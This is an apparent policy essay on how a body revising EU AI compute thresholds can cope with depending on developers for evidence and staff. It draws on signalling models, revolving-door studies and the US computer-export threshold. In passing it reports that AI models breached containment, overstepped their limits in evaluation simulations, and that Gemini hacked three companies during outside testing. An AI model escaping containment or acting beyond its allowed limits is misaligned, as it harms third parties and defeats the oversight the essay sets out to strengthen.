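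On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained to Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a complete picture, and had learned of some incidents from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

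A legal power to demand information is limited by what the developer itself knows. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, and it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. If the Commission had demanded a list of incidents a month earlier, Anthropic could have honestly answered that there were none.

The Scientific Panel contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and security. Punto Informatico also credits the panel's advice for the requests on security, testing and monitoring. That is doubtful because those requests went out in August, before the meeting. The panel's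 questions more likely went into the November round.

The Commission's account mentions no rapporteur and no authorisation by a third of the members. The panel seems to have made suggestions for requests that the AI Office was already going to send, which is quicker than the formal route but probably gives members no right to see the answers. The questions did not concern the threshold, but some of the answers could be useful for revising it. A list of the models that broke out, with their training compute, would show whether all of them were far above 10^25 operations or some were close to it.

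### Why a biased expert's advice is vague

If a panel cannot demand or check anything and has to rely on what a developer tells it, it cannot correct for the developer's bias by subtracting a little from whatever number the developer recommends. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in 1982.

In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, but wants a slightly different decision. Here, the decision-maker is a panel that sets the threshold rather than only advising on it, and the expert is a developer. In this example, the right threshold is between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, with every exponent equally likely, and only the developer knows it. On a scale where an exponent of 25 is 0 and an exponent of 27 is 1, the developer always wants the threshold 0.1 higher than the right value, which means about 1.6 times as much compute. The panel knows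 the developer has this preference. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen threshold and the one it wants, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

The panel can't rely on an exact figure from the developer. If the panel believed the figure, the developer would add 0.1 to the truth, and if the panel then subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the developer would add 0.2, and so on. A vague statement can be believable because exaggerating it means a big jump, and the developer doesn't want a threshold that is far too high either.

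With a bias of 0.1, the most informative advice that the panel can believe is whether the right value is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). If the panel hears "low", it chooses 0.15, the midpoint between 0 and 0.3. If it hears "high", it chooses 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1. These choices correspond to 10^25.3 and 10^26.3 operations of compute.

The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because a developer who knows that the right value is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, and 0.4 is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. In general, if the line is at x, the two choices are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and the developer at the line must be indifferent between them:

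x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.3.

A developer who knows that the right value is below the line prefers 0.15, and one who knows that it is above the line prefers 0.65, so both tell the truth. If the line were at 0.5, some developers would misreport. The panel would choose 0.25 after hearing "low" and 0.75 after hearing "high". A developer who knew that the right value was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would therefore say "high".

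When the right value is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L, choosing the middle gives an average squared error of L²/12. The panel's expected squared error is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. Without any advice, it would choose 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. A panel that refused to talk to the developer would do much worse than one that listened and allowed for its bias, even though the panel can't check anything the developer says.

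A stranger result is that the panel would do better still by letting the developer choose. The developer would always set the threshold 0.1 too high, for a squared error of 0.010. Wouter Dessein analysed this choice in a 2002 paper on delegation. If the panel keeps the decision, it loses most of the developer's knowledge, because only vague advice is credible. If it gives the decision away, it gets all of that knowledge plus a small, constant error. (This assumes that the developer may go slightly above 10^27 when the right value is near the top of the range.)

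The advantage disappears when the bias is larger:

| Who decides | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The panel, with the developer's advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| The developer | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |

The error from delegating is the square of the bias, so it grows without limit as the bias increases. The panel's own error is at most 0.083, because it can always ignore the developer and choose the middle of the range. Delegating produces the same error at a bias of about 0.29, which corresponds to a threshold 3.8 times too high. Advice stops helping at a slightly smaller bias, 0.25, because the panel can no longer trust even a report of "low" or "high".

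Real biases could easily be that large. A developer whose biggest model took 5 × 10^26 operations might want a threshold just above that figure even if the right one were 4 × 10^25, a bias of about 0.55. A real panel would also have to guess the size of the bias, whereas the model assumes the panel knows it exactly. Few people would want to hand the decision to a developer under those conditions. The case for listening to developers is stronger than the case for letting them decide, since a panel that discounts their advice properly never does worse, on average, than one that hears nothing.

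### When developers can withhold evidence but not fake it

A developer can support its claims by showing logs or test results to the panel, and if faking them would bring a large fine, the panel can mostly believe what it sees. The developer can still withhold the worst results. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding may not help, because a sceptical audience treats silence as bad news.

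With the same numbers, suppose the developer has a test result that reveals the right threshold. At first the panel responds to silence by choosing 0.5. A developer whose result points to 0.4 wants 0.5, so it says nothing. Every developer with a result between 0.3 and 0.5 does better by staying silent, while all the others do better by showing theirs. The panel can work out that silence means a result between 0.3 and 0.5, so it should choose 0.4. Now only developers with results between 0.2 and 0.4 stay silent, so the panel should choose 0.3. Repeating this reasoning lowers the panel's response to silence until it reaches 0. Since silence would then get the developer the lowest possible threshold, it shows its result whatever the result is, and the panel makes no error.

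This depends on the panel knowing that the developer has a result to show. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, and that the panel can't tell whether it did. The panel then can't punish silence without also punishing developers who have no result to show. By the same reasoning, the panel responds to silence by choosing 0.48, and developers with results between 0.28 and 0.48 withhold them. If the result supported a threshold of 4 × 10^25 operations, the panel would set one of about 9 × 10^25 without learning that the result existed.

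A list of the tests a developer has run could therefore be more useful to a panel than more results the developer has picked. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic took this approach to incidents by asking for all of them. Requiring developers to record each test for dangerous abilities before running it would extend the approach to evaluations. It would not help with results that nobody has noticed, such as the breaches that Anthropic found months after the first one occurred.

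A panel can also bring in an adviser whose bias is the opposite of the developer's. Suppose this adviser has the same test results but wants the threshold to be 0.1 too low. The adviser would publish all the results that the developer in the last example withheld, and the developer would publish the ones that point to a high threshold, so the panel would learn about every test. A second developer with the same results and the same bias would add nothing, since it would withhold the same results.

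Advisers who oppose a developer seldom have its test results. An advocacy group sees what developers publish, and a rival developer knows mostly about its own models. Inviting critics to a hearing gives the panel another opinion, but it won't reveal a test the developer hasn't disclosed unless one of the critics has had access to the model.

### Independent testing

Outside testers can supply evidence that a developer has not selected, and they don't have to be very accurate to be useful. In the example above, the panel's typical error when it relied on the developer's advice was about 0.175 (the square root of 0.031), which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in compute. An unbiased institute that estimated the right threshold from its own tests would match that advice if its typical error were just as large. If its typical error were a factor of 1.6, it would match the result of letting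 the developer decide, without the risk that the developer's bias is larger than expected.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. Neither sets a legal threshold, and both have worked mainly through voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has tested Anthropic's models. DN reports, from Anthropic's account, that two models overstepped their limits in simulations during evaluations by the institute and by Anthropic's own staff in July and August 2026.

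Voluntary access can come earlier than any access a regulator could demand, since it can include models not yet on the market. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Agence Europe reported, before the Commission had any power to require it. But a developer can also withdraw voluntary access or offer it to someone else. An institute that expects to need access again might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the developer, although this is a guess about incentives, not a finding.

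The EU has stronger legal powers but less experience using them. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to evaluate a model. If an appointment could compromise a member's work on a current panel task, the Commission must reassign that task. The Commission says the panel includes specialists in model evaluation and compute measurement, so it has some of the necessary skill. By the time of the autumn requests, though, the Commission had only asked for information.

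Developers of the most capable models must also use outside experts to test them, and the Commission sent guidance on how to do this along with its requests. Virkkunen said that advanced models had become harder to assess, and that good assessments required a high level of expertise and enough time. Such testing is only partly independent if the developer chooses the testers, pays them and decides what to publish. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

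In November 2026, several European policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers wrote an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. The signatories were writing about enforcement, but a body that revises thresholds needs the same information. Checking even a random sample of these claims would make it riskier for developers to submit false ones.

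### A panel with only published evidence

The UN panel sets no thresholds and cannot force developers to hand over anything. Its preliminary report warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab argue that the panel relied on much the same kind of evidence. They say its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles, and that the panel did not explain how it corrected for this.

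The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the figures are wrong. "Close to developers" is also broad enough to cover an independent group whose only tie is that a developer let it test a model. Excluding all such groups would leave the panel with very little evidence about the newest models. By the reasoning of Crawford and Sobel's model, the panel would be worse informed than if it had used the evidence and discounted it.

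Tucker and colleagues more modestly ask the panel to say whose evidence it admits and how it weighs the source of that evidence. For each test result, the panel could state who ran the test, who chose to publish it and whether anyone else had repeated it. A body revising a threshold could then give less weight to a finding that a model is harmless when only the model's developers had tested it.

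## Reliance on developers for staff: hiring, rotation and cooling-off periods

Knowing who ran a test is of little use to a panel unless at least one member can judge whether the test was any good. People mostly learn to do that by training or testing large models themselves, and many of those who have done so work for developers. A revising body can hire them, borrow them or try to manage without them. Some of those it hires will want to return to developers later, which may affect how they treat the companies while working for the body.

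### Experience and pay

The expertise needed to govern frontier AI lies almost entirely inside the regulated companies, according to von Knebel in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila. That is probably too strong for threshold revision as a whole, because academics, government institutes and independent evaluators also design tests for dangerous capabilities, and anyone with enough access to a finished model can run them. The claim is closer to the truth for expertise in training. It is hard to learn how engineers count the compute in a run of 10^26 operations, or how much of a model's ability came from later reinforcement learning, without working somewhere that does such runs.

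Von Knebel also says that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. The US patent office has a similar pay gap. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) put the pay of a patent examiner with two years' experience at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, including incentive pay. Law firms that file patent applications will pay the same person $100,000 or more, and up to $160,000 to start with a law degree. The office's incentive pay seldom exceeds 10% of base salary, so it can't close the gap, and many examiners leave. The gap is probably wider in AI, where developers compete for a smaller group of people.

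Low pay affects how long people stay as well as who applies. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American banking regulators. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started in 2008 did. People with a postgraduate or law degree left about two years earlier than others, a big difference when the median stay was six years. (People who put their CVs online may change jobs more than average, but that would not obviously explain the difference between degrees.)

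More of these regulators left for private jobs when the economy was doing well. If AI follows the same pattern, public bodies will lose staff fastest when developers are expanding most rapidly, which is also when compute thresholds go out of date soonest.

The European Union has 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models and gets outside advice from the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, but panel members do not serve full-time. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members are paid only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested, so a member who spends three months on a threshold opinion that the office did not request is not paid for that work. Members who are not being paid for a task can claim travel costs and sometimes subsistence.

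These terms suit people who already have a salary from an employer other than a developer. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, listed ten of its people on the panel, all of whom work at universities or research institutes. Because ELLIS is an academic network, the other 50 members may be more varied. But an engineer who has just left a developer would need another income, so the panel is unlikely to include one.

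Secondment is a cheaper way to get current knowledge. Von Knebel describes schemes in which the British civil service borrows experts from companies, Singapore does the same and also sends officials to companies, and Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. But borrowed experts take their knowledge with them when they leave, and they usually have an employer to return to. Von Knebel warns that a regulator can become more dependent if it keeps borrowing expertise without building its own. He recommends making knowledge transfer an explicit aim of each secondment and offering permanent staff competitive salaries and research budgets. In a threshold revision, a seconded engineer could teach staff how to check a developer's compute figures but stay out of discussions about where to set the threshold.

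### National quotas on the Scientific Panel

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, thinks national quotas have shrunk an already small pool of experts for the EU's scientific panel. The Commission needed member states' approval for the panel's rules, and Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the states used this power to insist on the quotas. He doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus can each supply an expert qualified to deal with advanced AI.

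The four-fifths rule reserves 48 of the 60 seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. (Zenner includes Switzerland, but the regulation counts only countries in the European Economic Area, which Switzerland is not part of.) Each of these 30 countries should also have at least one member. That fills 30 seats, another 18 must go to nationals of the same countries, and the last 12 are open to anyone. No country can have more than three members, however many outstanding candidates it has.

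The rule of one member per country has an exception for cases where no one from a country meets the selection criteria or where following the rule would leave the panel without expertise it needs. Zenner wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose people for their record of following frontier models and questioning what companies say about them. He also asked for independent evaluators and for researchers in their twenties and thirties, and warned against a panel of generalists and retirees.

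The quota is less restrictive than it sounds because it is based on nationality, not place of work. ELLIS's list includes an Italian at Oxford and a Spaniard at Cambridge, and three of the ten come from outside the EU (Ukraine, Egypt and China). An Irish engineer who had just left a laboratory in California would count toward the 48. The Commission also had hundreds of applications to choose from. A quota may also help a threshold change survive, because the Council can block it and governments might more readily accept advice that their own nationals helped to write. Zenner's objection is strongest for specialised skills such as measuring compute, where a country might have only one or two candidates who don't work for a developer.

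### What the hope of a job does to officials

The prospect of a job at a company can make an official softer or tougher, depending on why companies hire former officials. If they hire them for their contacts, officials have a reason to be friendly and let things pass. If they hire them for their skill, officials have a reason to work hard on difficult cases and be seen to win them. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls these the "rent-seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses, and researchers have found evidence for both.

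The clearest evidence of favours comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a short equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much protection the examiner gives a firm's application, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. The other two terms are how much protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. If θ is greater than zero, the examiner's wish for a job has gained the firm extra protection. θ is hard to estimate because x and η can rise together. An examiner who keeps seeing good applications from one firm may approve them on merit and also decide that the firm would be a good place to work.

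Tabakovic and Wollmann studied about 1.02 million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2015, and found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. That is 8.5 to 11.9 extra grants for every 100 applications. Examiners could not pick out easy applications from a favourite firm, because the patent office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random. The economists also compared how each examiner treated his or her future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms.

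Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but didn't. Firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer got about five extra grants per 100 applications, and the effect was larger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left for private practice also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference. Patents granted to future employers were cited 21% to 27% less often by later patents, which suggests that some of the granted patents were weak. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that none of this requires an explicit deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

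DeHaan and colleagues found something quite different at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC and 103 had joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

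SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while at the SEC. A future employer at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. But on some measures, future specialists were softer if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their next firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Contacts may have been worth more in those cases. Among a smaller group whose earlier careers were known, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did no better or worse than the rest.

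The SEC study covers only what happened after the SEC had brought a case, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by never bringing one. It also leaves out senior leaders and rulemaking. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but doubted that any single study could track every effect of the revolving door, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Cox and Thomas still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites* (2019).

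Lucca and colleagues tested the idea differently, on bank regulators. If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for private employers when their agency is being strict. The researchers counted severe enforcement orders by state and year and compared them with the job moves recorded in the CVs. In strict periods slightly more regulators left and many more people joined. Strictness was linked about six times as strongly to arrivals as to departures.

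This is evidence against a simple exchange of favours, but only at the level of whole agencies, since a few officials could have done favours without changing the totals. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve". Banks may also most need someone who understands the orders against them when regulators are strict, however lenient that person used to be.

Under the "regulatory schooling" explanation, people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge, so they may come to favour rules that are more complicated than necessary. The hiring data in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* fit this explanation. When the rules that applied to a company became more restrictive by one standard deviation, it appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators. An expert revising an AI threshold could make their own skills more valuable by proposing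 an elaborate method of counting compute that few people outside the panel understood. The method would look rigorous and might not favour any developer.

### From cases to rules

Most of this evidence concerns individual cases, whereas a threshold is a rule. The closest evidence on rule-makers is Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which Lucca and colleagues cite. It found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted for its side more often in their final year of service. If members of the Scientific Panel behaved the same way, the problem would be considerable, because the final year is half of their two-year term.

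Patent examiners went easy on future employers, while SEC lawyers got tougher. These findings may differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the SEC result does not concern how lawyers treated particular defendants, so a lawyer could have been tough in general and gentle with one firm. The jobs also differ. An examiner decides more or less alone, because busy supervisors approve most decisions without much checking, and each decision benefits one firm whose name is on the file. An SEC lawyer works in the open against skilled opponents who may later want to hire someone that good.

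Most work on a threshold is unlike either job, because a panel member has one vote in 60 and a new number affects every developer near it. One member could do little for a single company, and colleagues might notice the attempt. The rapporteur's position is closer to the patent examiner's. Most of the panel never sees a developer's confidential data, so few colleagues could tell whether the rapporteur's summary of it was too favourable. There are also few developers to work for, so it is easy to guess which one might be the next employer.

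Members should have the strongest incentive to show skill where others can judge their work. A member who designed a hard danger test that caught something a developer had missed would impress that developer's safety team, and probably those of its competitors too.

### Terms of office

A limit on how long experts serve gives them less time to grow close to the companies and brings in people who did not help to set the old threshold. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve short, two-year terms, but the regulation sets no maximum number of renewals. Nobody can be chair or vice-chair for more than two full terms in a row. All members of the UN panel serve the same three-year term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Members of the board proposed in California's SB 1047 could have served for eight years.

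Renewable terms do not require members to rotate off. A member who wants another two years depends on the Commission for reappointment and may hesitate to publish an opinion that embarrasses it. A single longer term would remove that worry but make it harder to drop someone who contributes nothing.

The number of experts a strict limit would require is the number of seats times ten years, divided by the limit. The last column of the table assumes that a new member needs six months to become useful and that the panel replaces members gradually.

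| Longest service allowed | Experts needed in ten years for 60 seats | Of these, EU or EEA nationals (at least) | Members still learning at any time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 300 | 240 | 15 |
| 4 years | 150 | 120 | 7 or 8 |
| 8 years | 75 | 60 | about 4 |

If every country had one seat and members could serve for only two years, Malta would need five qualified people in a decade, none of them working for a developer. A four-year limit would reduce that to two or three. Zenner's concern about the size of the pool therefore becomes much more serious if the EU combines quotas with fast rotation. Letting former members return after a break would reduce the number of people needed, as would a longer limit for those with the rarest skills.

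All 60 members of the Scientific Panel start together, so a strict two-year limit would also replace them all around June 2028. The Commission's report on its power to change the threshold is due five months later, so the Commission would be seeking advice from members who were all still new to the work. If half the seats changed every two years, each member could serve four years and at least 30 would always have experience. Replacements could come from the EU's existing reserve list, where qualified applicants who are not selected stay for the length of the panel's term.

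Fast rotation also moves influence to whoever stays. After two or three changes of membership, only the Commission staff who run the panel's secretariat would remember why an earlier opinion had rejected a particular number, and new members would have to rely on them for that history.

### What changes when the examiner changes

American banking law allows an unusually good test of whether changing the examiner changes the result. Since the 1990s, federal and state supervisors have alternated in examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Because the law sets the schedule in advance, federal examiners are not especially likely to arrive when a bank is in trouble. If they consistently give the same banks worse ratings than state examiners do, the difference must come from the examiners.

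*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of this by raising ratings more often. The sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010 (American Banker, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*). The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably leaves examiners the most room for opinion.

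The disagreement could mean that the federal examiners were too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened afterwards. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and failed banks there lost more of their value. The main causes of leniency seemed to be concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the revolving door as a cause.

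Replacing individual state examiners would have done little about those causes, because their successors would have had the same budget and the same worries about the local economy. Similarly, any expert who answers to a government with a promising local AI developer may lean toward a higher threshold, and a term limit would bring in another expert in the same position.

Taking turns also made supervision more lenient overall, because the stricter examiner was there only every other time. Before the law changed, both supervisors oversaw a bank at the same time. A body that brought in a sceptical outside team for every second threshold revision might also become more lenient, particularly if the regular team could undo the outside team's work at the next revision.

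Studies of auditors offer little support for the idea that newcomers see more clearly. American law requires the partner who leads a company's audit to hand the role to someone else after five years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied a large sample of listed American companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, they found no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh perspective. Audits took more hours after a forced change. Accounting Today's *Studies question need for auditor rotation* describes one study that found quality fell when a new partner took over, perhaps because knowledge of the client was lost.

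These results may understate what rotation can do. The new partner comes from the same audit firm, inherits its files and is paid by the same client, so the change is small. Five years may also be too short for the damage from familiarity to show. A new panel member from another university would bring more independence than a new audit partner does, but would inherit less from their predecessor. Gipper and colleagues found that audit firms prepare for a handover by having the next partner shadow the current one. A panel could easily copy this by letting people on the reserve list sit in on its meetings for the last six months of a term, if they signed the same confidentiality declaration as members.

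The case for rotation is therefore weaker than it first appears if a body worries mainly about its members' friendships, but stronger if it worries that members will defend a threshold they chose themselves. Audit partners rarely have to reverse their own public recommendations, whereas a panel that revises its threshold every few years would have to do so regularly.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period addresses officials' hope of a job by making them wait for it. American bank regulators must wait a year before taking any paid work from an institution they supervised. The SEC's rule for senior officials is looser. Robert Khuzami, the agency's former head of enforcement, could join the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, but for a year he could not personally appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could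 still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes.

The regulation on the EU's Scientific Panel bans members from having jobs or contracts with developers during their term of office, but it sets no cooling-off period before or after. Someone could leave a developer the day before joining the panel and return the day after leaving it. They would still have to declare the old job on joining and keep the panel's secrets after leaving.

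Von Knebel suggests that governments consider making regulators wait at least two years before working for companies they used to oversee. He also recognises that talented people may not take a job that closes off the next one. On the patent office's pay figures, an examiner earning $104,000 who could earn $160,000 at a law firm would lose $56,000 for every year of waiting, assuming that he or she earned the same public salary in the meantime. Spread over four years of service, that is equivalent to a pay cut of about 13% for a one-year wait and about 27% for a two-year wait. The office's usual incentive pay could not fully make up either loss.

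All three teams that studied the revolving door hesitate to recommend tighter limits. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose results are the most worrying, caution that the hope of a private job may make examiners work much harder, even if it biases them. DeHaan and colleagues expect that an agency that banned moves to private jobs would have to pay more or hire weaker lawyers. Lucca and colleagues think stricter limits could make it harder for regulators to recruit and keep good people if nothing else changed.

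A cooling-off period would affect members of a part-time panel unequally. A professor with a permanent post gives up very little by promising not to join a developer for two years, but a 28-year-old evaluator who serves one term and then waits two years gives up four years of the best-paid work in the field, in return for travel expenses and perhaps some fees. A long cooling-off period for everyone would therefore tend to keep out the younger, hands-on people whom Zenner wants on the panel.

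A waiting period before appointment has a different drawback, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, an engineer who had left a developer two years ago and learned nothing since would overestimate that compute by a factor of four. An error that large could do more harm to a threshold than the engineer's loyalty to an old employer. The SEC study found no sign that lawyers from private practice were more lenient, but it included few of them, and none were writing rules.

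The scope of a ban matters as much as its length. Patent examiners also favoured firms that never hired them, so a ban on joining one particular company would have missed much of the problem. A threshold affects every developer near it, so a ban would have to cover all of them to be effective. That would leave an AI specialist with far fewer potential employers than a lawyer or a banker has.

A ban could instead cover only the rapporteur and two contributors on a threshold task. The Commission could ask those three to wait a year before working for any developer, and pay them for that year. At €150,000 each, this would cost €450,000 per revision. Paying all 60 members the same amount would cost €9 million, mostly for people who had only voted.

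## What happened when industry helped set technical limits

A cooling-off period restrains only the members of a revising body, but companies can get a technical limit changed without having anyone on that body. In August 2001 an alliance of American computer companies asked the US Department of Commerce for a higher threshold on computer exports, and five months later President George W. Bush more than doubled it. That threshold is the closest precedent for AI thresholds because it too was based on computing power. Companies have also influenced limits on chemicals in workplace air, capital rules for banks and the European standards that support the AI Act. They had seats on some of the bodies that set these rules but not on others.

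### Export limits on powerful computers

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons. Until 2006 it measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above the threshold to any of about 50 countries that worried the US government, including China, India and Russia.

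The President decided where the threshold went, with help from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. Commerce took advice from a technical committee on which both industry and government sat. It chose the industry members from companies whose products the controls covered or might soon cover, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.)

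GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that presidents revised the threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised it almost a thousandfold, which implies a starting point near 200 MTOPS. From January 1996, civilian buyers in the group of countries that includes China could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers could get up to 2,000. Three increases in 1999 and 2000 took the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS for both kinds of buyer, and two more followed within 17 months.

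Faster hardware explains much of this. The last column of the table shows how the threshold would have risen if 7,000 had been right in January 1996 and computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, a common rule of thumb at the time.

| Date | Actual threshold (MTOPS) | Threshold that kept pace with hardware |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 58,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 71,000 |
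| January 2002 | 190,000 | 112,000 |

On this assumption, the threshold was too low in 2000, about right in January 2001, and then 70% too high, which is equivalent to about 14 months of hardware progress. Hardware progress is therefore a good reason for most of the increases but a poor one for the last.

It also doesn't settle whether a higher threshold was safe. A law that Congress passed in 1997 required the President to justify each increase by reporting on:

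- whether foreign countries could supply computers between the old and new thresholds
- all the military uses of such computers
- how those uses would affect national security

GAO repeatedly found fault with the justifications for the increases. It could not assess the argument for the July 1999 increase because officials had called the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the report on the January 2001 increase left out some military uses and did not assess the effect on national security.

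The January 2002 increase is the clearest example of officials relying on industry. Companies told them that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take the sales if the threshold wasn't raised. These servers came close to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report named ten companies as makers of them, but when GAO contacted all ten, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Unisys's director of government affairs was co-chairman of the alliance that had asked for the increase.

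The Commerce Department had a formal procedure for checking what foreign companies could supply. Officials told GAO that they had not used it because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. Defense officials said that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses, even though computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs.

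Commerce and State defended the increase, arguing that buyers could already get round the controls by linking many small computers into a cluster. The technical committee had reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS in May 1999, and a government weapons laboratory confirmed this nine months later, so the industry's advice was correct and could be checked independently. GAO had called the controls ineffective for the same reason in 2000. But in 2002 it replied that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that a Defense study had found they could not match a single large machine.

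This argument reflected a disagreement about what the threshold was for. An Energy Department study concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Someone concerned only with danger might have kept the threshold near that level, while someone who thought a control was useless once buyers could get around it would have raised it much higher. A panel revising an AI threshold could face the same choice if freely downloadable models from abroad had already passed the American or European threshold.

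The evidence of capture is stronger than in most cases. The companies asked for the change, the officials who prepared the report confirmed that the letter had prompted it, and a central factual claim was wrong. But nobody showed that the companies knew it was wrong, and they may have been too optimistic about a new chip. Commerce also rejected a similar claim from makers of semiconductor equipment, who had better evidence. The practical damage is uncertain too. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, so the old threshold was blocking very few sales. However, a licence did let the government set conditions on how the buyer used the machine.

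Raising a licence threshold can also shift work from the government to companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 increase, which drew on a Stanford University study. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over screening buyers and reporting on them. GAO found that the information they sent the government was incomplete. The increase therefore made it harder to tell whether the new threshold was right.

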